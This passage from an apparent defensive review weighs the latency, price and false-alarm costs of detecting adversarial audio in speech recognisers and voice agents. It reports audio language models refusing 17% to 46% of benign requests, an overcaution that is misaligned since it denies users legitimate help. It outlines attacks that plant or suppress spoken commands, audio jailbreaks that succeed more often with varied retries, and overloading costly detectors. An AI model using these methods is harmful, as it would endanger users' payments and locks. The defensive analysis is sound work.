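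The second detector must also work well on the cases that are difficult for the first. Rajaratnam and Kalita suggested combining flooding with their earlier compression and filtering probes, which had higher precision but lower recall. For a full recogniser with DistriBlock as the first stage, flooding is a doubtful second stage because it was less accurate on the same clips and had the longest measured running time. Precision-varying prediction would take 0.08 seconds per recording even if it ran on all of them, and Pizarro and colleagues have shown that combining it with DistriBlock's entropy score improves detection of ordinary attacks.

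## Latency, price and false alarms in deployed speech systems

It is unclear whether any commercial speech service runs a query-based detector. None of the detector studies discussed so far reports that a provider uses its method in a product. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Pricing* lists charges for toxicity detection and for removing personal information, but none for detecting adversarial audio. A provider might still run a detector without advertising it, to avoid helping attackers prepare. Any estimate of a detector's cost in practice therefore has to start from measurements of ordinary speech services.

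### How long users already wait

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) reports how long three voice agents took to start answering the same recorded lines, measured from the end of each line. Two of the agents, built with the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, chain a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The third uses GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly. The median wait was 2.6 seconds with Pipecat, 3.1 with LiveKit and 2.4 with GPT-Live. Consumer apps may be faster. *TASTE2* (2026) reports an average of 1.4 seconds before ChatGPT Voice began to speak, though from only five measurements.

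*EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, counts a reply as late after 2.75 seconds, or after 4 seconds if the agent had to call another program. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, median waits were 1.8 to 2.1 seconds without such a call and 2.8 to 3.2 seconds with one. A detector could therefore add 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to a typical reply without making it late. The slowest 5% of replies already took more than 4.5 seconds.

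A detector can run for some time without making the caller wait longer. In the Pipecat and LiveKit agents, the final transcript was ready about 0.23 seconds after the caller stopped speaking, almost always before the system had decided that the caller had finished. The language model then needed another 0.7 seconds to begin its reply. A detector could run during both periods. With Pipecat, it would have more than a second before it delayed a reply that involved no other program. That is ample time for the three runs of precision-varying prediction, which took 0.08 seconds when Pizarro and colleagues timed them, but not for noise flooding, which took 7.36 seconds.

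### The delay for a five-second command

The delay from extra queries depends mostly on how the recogniser produces its text. *NLE* (Dekel, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) compares three recognisers built on the same audio network: a CTC model, one that uses a language model to correct the CTC transcript in one pass, and one that uses a language model to write the transcript one token at a time. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card, they processed single clips 760, 322 and 12 times faster than real time, respectively. The table applies these speeds to a five-second command, with the queries run in sequence. One query is an ordinary transcription without a detector.

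| Queries | CTC | Correction in one pass | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 s | 0.016 s | 0.42 s |
| 3 | 0.02 s | 0.05 s | 1.3 s |
| 10 | 0.07 s | 0.16 s | 4.2 s |
| 50 | 0.33 s | 0.78 s | 21 s |

With a CTC model on this hardware, 50 queries in sequence would be tolerable, but three queries to the slowest model would use up most of the spare time in a conversation. Many recognisers fall between these extremes. *MDM-ASR* (2026), for example, reports a speed of 47 times real time on an older card, or about 0.1 seconds per query.

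If each query ran on its own card, any number of them would take about as long as one. A single card can also process several copies as a batch. At Dekel and colleagues' speeds for batches of 96 clips, 50 copies of the command would take roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds with the CTC model and 0.6 to 1.1 seconds with the slowest one. Batching makes 50 queries feasible for all three models, but only if the detector chooses its probes in advance and the card has enough memory for them.

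Published speeds can be a misleading guide to delay. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of recognisers, notes that its speed measure can describe either a single clip or a batch. Dekel and colleagues' slowest model ran at 430 times real time in batches, 36 times its speed on single clips. A defender who used the batch figure for a sequential search would expect 50 queries to take 0.6 seconds instead of 21.

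A company that buys transcription over the internet also has to wait for the audio and the result to travel. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' calibration tests, the round trip to a LiveKit server took about a quarter of a second. At that rate, 50 sequential queries would add about 13 seconds of network delay, however fast the recogniser was. Searches that choose each query after seeing the previous result are therefore more practical for the recogniser's provider than for its customers.

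### The bill for a five-second command

Providers charge by audio length, so running queries in parallel does not reduce the bill. The table shows the cost of 1,000 five-second commands at three 2026 per-minute prices: OpenAI's price for recorded audio ($0.0045, *GPT Transcribe*), Google Cloud's standard starting price ($0.016, *Speech-to-Text pricing*) and AWS's example price for recorded audio ($0.006).

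| Queries per command | OpenAI | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.38 | $1.33 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $1.13 | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $3.75 | $13.33 | $15.00 |
| 50 | $18.75 | $66.67 | $75.00 |

AWS is the most expensive in this example, despite its low price per minute, because it charges for at least 15 seconds per request. A customer could join three copies of a command into one request and pay no more than for one copy. But the recogniser might then use words from one copy to interpret the next, which would make the transcripts more alike and could hide an attack.

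AWS also charges only once for a two-channel recording. If the service transcribes the channels independently, a customer could run a single-probe detector at no extra charge by putting the original in one channel and an altered copy in the other. Google Cloud charges for each channel.

Google Cloud's volume discounts reduce the cost of extra queries for large customers. A company that transcribes 100,000 minutes a month pays $1,600. With 50 queries per recording, it would pay $33,000, which is about 21 times as much rather than 50 times. For a service with thin margins, even three queries may be hard to justify, since catching a rare attack would mean tripling the bill for every command.

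OpenAI's live transcription model, *GPT Live Transcribe*, costs $0.017 per minute, nearly four times the price for recorded audio. If a customer saved money by using the live model only for the original and the cheaper one for the probes, the detector would be comparing two different recognisers, which can disagree about benign speech even when the probe has had no effect.

### Speech that arrives as a stream

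A live service sends parts of the transcript while the person is still talking, so a detector that needs the whole utterance cannot check the first words as they appear. The system must either hold them back until the check ends or act on them and risk having to undo the result. Acting early is acceptable for live captions, which the system can correct on the screen, but not for making a payment or unlocking a door.

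Some probes can run while the person is still speaking. The recogniser could process a second stream with added noise while the detector compares the two growing transcripts. This could reveal an attack before the speaker has finished, but the detector could not clear the recording until the end. Noise flooding could work the same way with one stream per noise level, but every level would then run for every recording, so it would lose the savings from stopping early.

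Each extra stream needs computing power for as long as the person speaks. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) estimates the delay of a streaming recogniser as

delay ≈ built-in delay + chunk length / speed,

where a chunk is the piece of audio that the model processes at once and speed is a multiple of real time. Suppose a device runs at five times real time and uses half-second chunks. One stream adds 0.1 seconds of computing per chunk. Four streams that share the processor equally run at 1.25 times real time and add 0.4 seconds. With six streams, the device falls further and further behind the speaker.

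Streaming would also weaken temporal dependency detection, which compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the same part of the full transcript. If a recogniser never uses later audio, the two match even when someone has tampered with the recording. They could differ only if the decoder later revised its output.

### Keyword devices and audio language models

A keyword classifier on a battery-powered device is a small model, so each query takes little energy, but it runs all day. A detector that probed every second of sound with 50 queries would multiply the energy used for recognition by about 50. Probing only when the model reports a keyword uses much less energy. If the model runs once a second and reports 20 keywords a day, 47 queries per keyword add 940 runs to the usual 86,400, or about 1%. However, this approach would miss attacks that stop the model from detecting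 a keyword, because they never trigger the check.

Audio language models are at the slow extreme. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 2.3 seconds of model time per request on ten open models. They sent one request at a time and used one or two consumer graphics cards per model. The requests were harmful and in synthetic speech. The models refused most of them, and refusals are short, which lowers the average. Requests that all ten models answered took 5.4 seconds on average, so three queries in sequence would take about 16 seconds and ten would take 54.

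These times cover the whole answer, but a detector could stop each answer after a few words. Refused requests produced 78 tokens on average and answered ones 276. A straight line through the two averages suggests about 0.9 seconds before the first token and 0.016 seconds for each one after it. At that rate, comparing only the first 20 tokens would take about 1.2 seconds per query, which is still slow for a conversation.

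Probing a continuous voice session is harder still. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-Live at $0.05 per minute, with tools and supporting models charged separately, so three parallel sessions would cost $0.15 per minute before those charges. Once the sessions had given different replies, their conversations would diverge, and later differences would reveal little about the audio.

These models already refuse many harmless requests. Without any added defence, Feng and colleagues' models refused 17% of 100 benign requests from a safety benchmark. A separate filter for harmful speech took only 0.14 seconds per request but raised the refusal rate to 31%. Instructing the models to refuse harmful requests raised it to 46%. Both defences screen for harmful content rather than altered audio, so a detector of adversarial speech would have different error rates, but its false alarms would add to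 these refusals.

### Why most alarms would be false

The best version of noise flooding had a recall of 93.5% and a false positive rate of 8% on single words. Suppose a detector has those rates and one input in 1,000 is an attack. In a million inputs, it would catch 935 of the 1,000 attacks and flag 79,920 of the 999,000 benign inputs. Only 935 of the 80,855 alarms, about 1.2%, would be real.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

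πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table shows this share for a constant recall of 93.5%. Holding recall constant is optimistic, because a threshold that reduces false alarms usually misses more attacks.

| Attacks among all inputs | 8% false positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 8.6% | 48% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

No one knows what share of inputs to speech services are attacks. If it is one in 1,000, the false positive rate must be below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. Most detector tests are too small to show such a low rate. When a test of n benign recordings produces no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 benign recordings with no false alarms, and the original noise flooding test had 900.

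For someone who gives 20 commands a day, a false positive rate of 8% means about 1.6 false alarms a day. At 0.1%, there would be one every 50 days.

Whether the detector is worthwhile depends on what the system does after an alarm. In the example with one attack per 1,000 inputs, the detector raises about 85 false alarms for each attack it catches. If users spend five seconds repeating or confirming a command after each false alarm, they spend about seven minutes in total for each attack caught. That is worthwhile if the attack would have emptied a bank account, but not if it would have played the wrong song. The burden is much greater if the system blocks the command outright or sends each alarm to a human reviewer.

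### Short commands, noisy rooms and accents

Short commands are a serious problem for some detectors but not for others. Temporal dependency flagged at least a fifth of 500 short benign clips, but Park and colleagues found no false alarms on the same clips with the low-pass filter, simulated echo or logit noising. With 500 clips, the true false-alarm rates of these three detectors could still be as high as 0.6%, but short length alone evidently did not cause them to raise false alarms.

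Playing benign clips through a loudspeaker in a small room and recording them again raised the false alarm rate of three of the five detectors that Park and colleagues compared. The largest rise, from 1.2% to 5.4%, was for the version of temporal dependency that transcribes the first half of each clip. A noisier room, such as a kitchen with the television on, would probably be harder for the detectors.

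A distant microphone makes recognition much less reliable. Dekel and colleagues' CTC model got 9.4% of words wrong on meetings recorded with headsets and 24.4% wrong on those recorded with a single distant microphone. Words that the recogniser barely gets right should also change more easily under a probe, although Dekel and colleagues did not test detectors.

Precision-varying prediction may be less affected by difficult recordings. On the harder part of an audiobook test set, switching the number format changed each Whisper model's error rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. The error rate of one older convolutional and recurrent model rose from 8.6% to 12.0%, so this stability depends on the recogniser. The transcripts may also have changed even where the error rate barely moved, because a format could correct one word and get another wrong.

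There is less evidence on how accents affect false alarms. The rates quoted so far are averages over all speakers, which can hide differences between groups. If a recogniser is less certain about some accents, a detector that measures stability will probably flag those speakers more often. For example, a service with an overall false positive rate of 5% might wrongly flag 4% of the commands from nine tenths of its users and 14% of those from the rest. A provider should therefore measure false alarms separately for different accents, rooms and command lengths before it lets a detector block anything.

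### Checking only risky commands

A service can avoid most of the added latency, expense and false alarms by checking only commands that could do serious harm, such as payments, purchases and door locks. If 2% of commands are risky and each of those takes 50 queries in total, the average rises from one query per command to 1.98, so the bill roughly doubles instead of growing fiftyfold. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would have a false alarm about once a month, even at a false positive rate of 8%.

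This arrangement works well against targeted attacks that plant a risky command, such as "open the front door", because the command appears in the transcript and triggers the check. It works less well when the attacker wants to suppress a command. If "lock the door" is transcribed as a harmless question about the weather, nothing in the transcript triggers a check. An attacker could also divide the harm among several commands that each look innocent, for example by adding a new contact first and sending a message later. For agents that call other programs, the service should therefore base its decision to check on the action the agent is about to take as well as on the words.

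Payments may also produce more false alarms than other commands. If recognisers are often unsure of amounts in benign speech, a probe may easily change the amounts they transcribe. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' test, the recogniser used by the Pipecat and LiveKit agents got about 5% to 6% of all words wrong but about 13% of amounts. GPT-Live got 2.9% of amounts wrong. The test used telephone-quality recordings of one Spanish speaker, so these rates may not carry over to other settings.

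If the system reads back the amount and the recipient and asks the user to confirm, the user can catch both recognition errors and attacks. But the confirmation has to be hard to give by accident. When Popoca Moran and colleagues played short acknowledgements such as "ok" while the agent was talking, the Pipecat agent took one as acceptance and recorded an agreement in 3 of 15 calls, and the LiveKit agent did so in 2 of 15. An attacker who controls the audio could also add a "yes" at the right moment. Requiring a button press on the user's phone or a code avoids this because the attacker cannot supply either through the microphone.

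For rare and dangerous actions, asking the user to confirm every time is probably better than using a detector to decide when to ask. A detector with 93.5% recall would miss 6.5% of attacks, and an informed attacker could raise that share. A detector makes more sense for commands that are too frequent to confirm every time but still worth some protection. Fixed limits, such as a spending cap, also help because they apply whatever the recogniser transcribes. In the negotiation test, a separate program rejected any price above a maximum hidden from the voice agent.

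### Overloading the service

Checks that require a lot of computation give an attacker a new way to disrupt a service. Noise flooding makes the most queries on benign recordings, so the attacker does not need an adversarial example.

Suppose a service can run its recogniser 1,000 times a second and normally handles 400 recordings a second with one query each. Without a detector, an attacker would have to send 600 extra recordings a second to use up the spare capacity. If the service also checks suspicious or risky recordings with 50 queries each, 12 such recordings a second are enough. Longer recordings make this worse because each query takes more time.

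A company that buys transcription could face a large bill instead of a slow service. At Google Cloud's listed prices, transcribing a million five-second recordings in a month costs $1,333 with one query each and about $30,000 with 50 queries each. Google Cloud also charges for requests that return an empty transcript, so an attacker could run up the bill without sending speech.

The service can limit the damage by capping the number of queries and the length of the recordings it checks. It can also set each user's quota in model runs instead of requests, so that someone whose requests trigger more runs reaches the limit sooner. Quotas also help against some attacks that rely on repeated attempts. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, 7% of harmful requests succeeded when spoken once in a neutral voice, compared with 46% when the attacker could try 20 versions with different languages, accents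 and speaking styles.

The provider must also decide what happens when the detector has no capacity left. If the service skips the check, an attacker can overload the detector and then send the adversarial recording. If the service rejects everything it cannot check, the overload also blocks honest users. With selective checking, the service can keep carrying out harmless commands and require a button press or a code for payments and door locks until the detector has capacity again.
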